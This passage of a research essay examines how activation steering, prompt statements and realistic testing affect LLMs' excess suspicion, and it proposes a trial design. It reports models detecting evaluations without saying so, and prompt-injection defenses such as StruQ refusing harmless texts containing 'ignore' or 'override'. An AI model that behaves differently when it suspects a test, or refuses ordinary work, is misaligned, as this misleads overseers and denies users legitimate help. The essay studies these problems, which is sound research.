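The formula also implies that enough text can undo the steering. Suppose *b* is −2 and both *γ* and *α* are 0.5. Without steering, the model has an even chance of answering in character after 16 examples, because −2 + 0.5 · √16 = 0. Steering that subtracts another 2 raises the number of examples to 64. A long enough suspicious conversation might therefore bring back a suspicion that steering had suppressed. But the formula only holds at moderate steering strengths, and in some models steering had no clear effect.

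Subtracting a suspicion direction doesn't update a model's knowledge. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* notes that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet access when it accused Andrej Karpathy of trickery. Subtraction might have stopped the accusation, but Gemini would still have had the wrong year. The user's evidence didn't persuade it, and it accepted the date only once it could search the web itself. Search won't always work, because Gemini also dismissed some of its own search results as simulated.

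Stating the date in the prompt helps, but perhaps only partly. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) compares the year models give when asked with the year implied by their verbs when they continue phrases such as "In 2019 there". Continuing with "was" treats 2019 as the past, and continuing with "will" treats it as the future. Across 351 target years, stating the year in the prompt changed the models' direct answer 94.6% of the time, but changed the year implied by their verbs only 1.7% of the time. Fine-tuning on text with shifted dates moved the implied year to the target in just one of eight models. A model that states the date correctly but still writes as if it were two years earlier might well treat current news as odd, though nobody has shown that this leftover assumption causes suspicion.

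Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation. On a set of harmful requests, telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the share of answers with the sign from 5% to 94%. Such statements in the prompt had a stronger effect than steering with a direction for evaluation suspicion.

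This supports using the prompt, but doesn't necessarily show that evidence helps. The same statement raised the share from 15% to 62% on a collection of real users' conversations, so it made the model more suspicious of ordinary messages too. In one set of agent scenarios, the share barely changed, from 0.2% to 0.4%. Models can also overreact to a bare assertion. When Laubrock's prompts stated how common AI-written texts were, most of the finished assistants adjusted their answers by more than the statement justified. An attacker can also write an assertion, so it is safer to give an agent something it can check, such as a clock or a search tool.

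Evaluation suspicion is often correct, so developers can make tests more realistic instead of changing the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's evaluation suspicion in simulated deployments was within 2.6 times its rate in real use on all three measures, while handcrafted tests produced much higher rates. Some suspicion will probably remain. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that certain risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody is likely to give a model yet, so a model can reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

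Training can also reward suspicion directly. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined models trained to resist hidden instructions, using 61 harmless texts that contained words such as "ignore" or "override". A model trained with one method, StruQ, refused about 70% of them, including documentation that began "To ignore whitespace differences". A model trained with another, SecAlign, refused at most 6.7% of the general texts but 45% to 65% of those about security. These models seem to have learned to associate certain words with attacks rather than to recognize attacks. Subtracting a suspicion direction might make them refuse less, but they would still react to the same words, as would a new version trained on the same data.

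### The case for reducing suspicion anyway

Reducing false accusations helps even when their cause remains. The steered email assistant wrongly flags 170 fewer messages, so the senders of those messages don't have to prove their innocence to it. If the assistant only gives advice and someone else checks for attacks, the additional attacks it misses may matter little.

In some cases the threshold is also what needs correcting. For example, a model might learn to suspect tests when 90% of its tasks are tests, then work where only 5% are. An ideal observer would lower its log-odds of "test" by the same amount, about 5.1, for every conversation. Bigelow and colleagues attribute this kind of change to steering.

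Choosing how strongly to steer is difficult, but a developer can do it with a fairly small set of labelled cases. Dong and colleagues tested five models on five benchmarks, steering them towards acting. Accuracy, averaged over cases where the model should act and cases where it shouldn't, fell in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark. It fell in only one when they used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering. On benchmarks with a fixed answer word, making that word more or less likely worked equally well, so a developer should try this first.

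Steering a model to reduce its suspicion can hide the underlying problem. A developer who sees only the steered model's calm replies has less reason to look for the training data that caused the suspicion. Measuring the unsteered model from time to time would avoid this.

### An adequate trial

The suspicious Llama model that Milano and Marocco trained would be a good subject, because its suspicion is strong and the original Llama model shows what a normal level looks like. The trial would compare at least five conditions:

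- no intervention
- subtracting a threat-attribution direction
- subtracting a random direction of the same length
- supplying relevant facts and a way to check them
- further training on pairs of responses in which the better one fits the evidence.

Test material should consist of pairs that differ in one decisive fact. For example, a supplier writes with new bank details, and a call to the supplier's usual number either confirms the change or reveals that nobody there knows about it. Everything else stays the same, so a model can't succeed by reacting to the word "urgent". Some harmless versions should contain alarming words. The material should also include the tool outputs that an agent would read, because a low false-positive rate on other text may not carry over to them. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of tool outputs.

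The trial also needs many hostile cases. In the email example, with 100 hostile messages, the standard error of the change in *d′* is about 0.23 if we treat the two runs as independent, so a real improvement of 0.3 could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 hostile messages, the standard error falls to about 0.11.

| What to measure | How | Result that would count against the method |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms and misses | Report both, with *d′* and *c*, for each type of material | Misses rise and *d′* stays the same |
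| Behaviour | Give the model email and payment tools, and count finished tasks, needless checks and hostile instructions followed | The questionnaire score improves but the actions don't |
| Reasoning text | Have coders who don't know the condition mark accusations, repeated checks and dismissed evidence | Accusations disappear from the text but the model still blocks harmless messages |
| Relapse | Stop the steering and keep measuring | Suspicion returns |

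Half of the questions should ask whether a message is hostile and half whether it is harmless. Dong and colleagues found that most of the shift they had trained into their models was a preference for answering "yes", which could be detected only with reversed questions. The reasoning text should be compared with behaviour because a model can be suspicious without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests much more often than Opus 4.5 when asked (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned them less often when not asked (2.3% against 11.0%). The trial should also include broad tests for side effects.

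The trial should measure relapse in several ways. In a new conversation without steering, suspicion should return to its original level, since steering doesn't change the weights. If steering stops halfway through a conversation, the model's earlier calm replies may keep it calm for a while, and the trial should record how many turns this lasts. Some conversations should begin with all three dispositions already visible, because Lee and colleagues found that symptoms active together can resist correction.

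For the condition that changes the weights, the researchers should measure suspicion again after another round of ordinary fine-tuning. They could also train a copy to imitate the steered model, as Dong and colleagues did, and check whether its lower suspicion lasts through the same fine-tuning.
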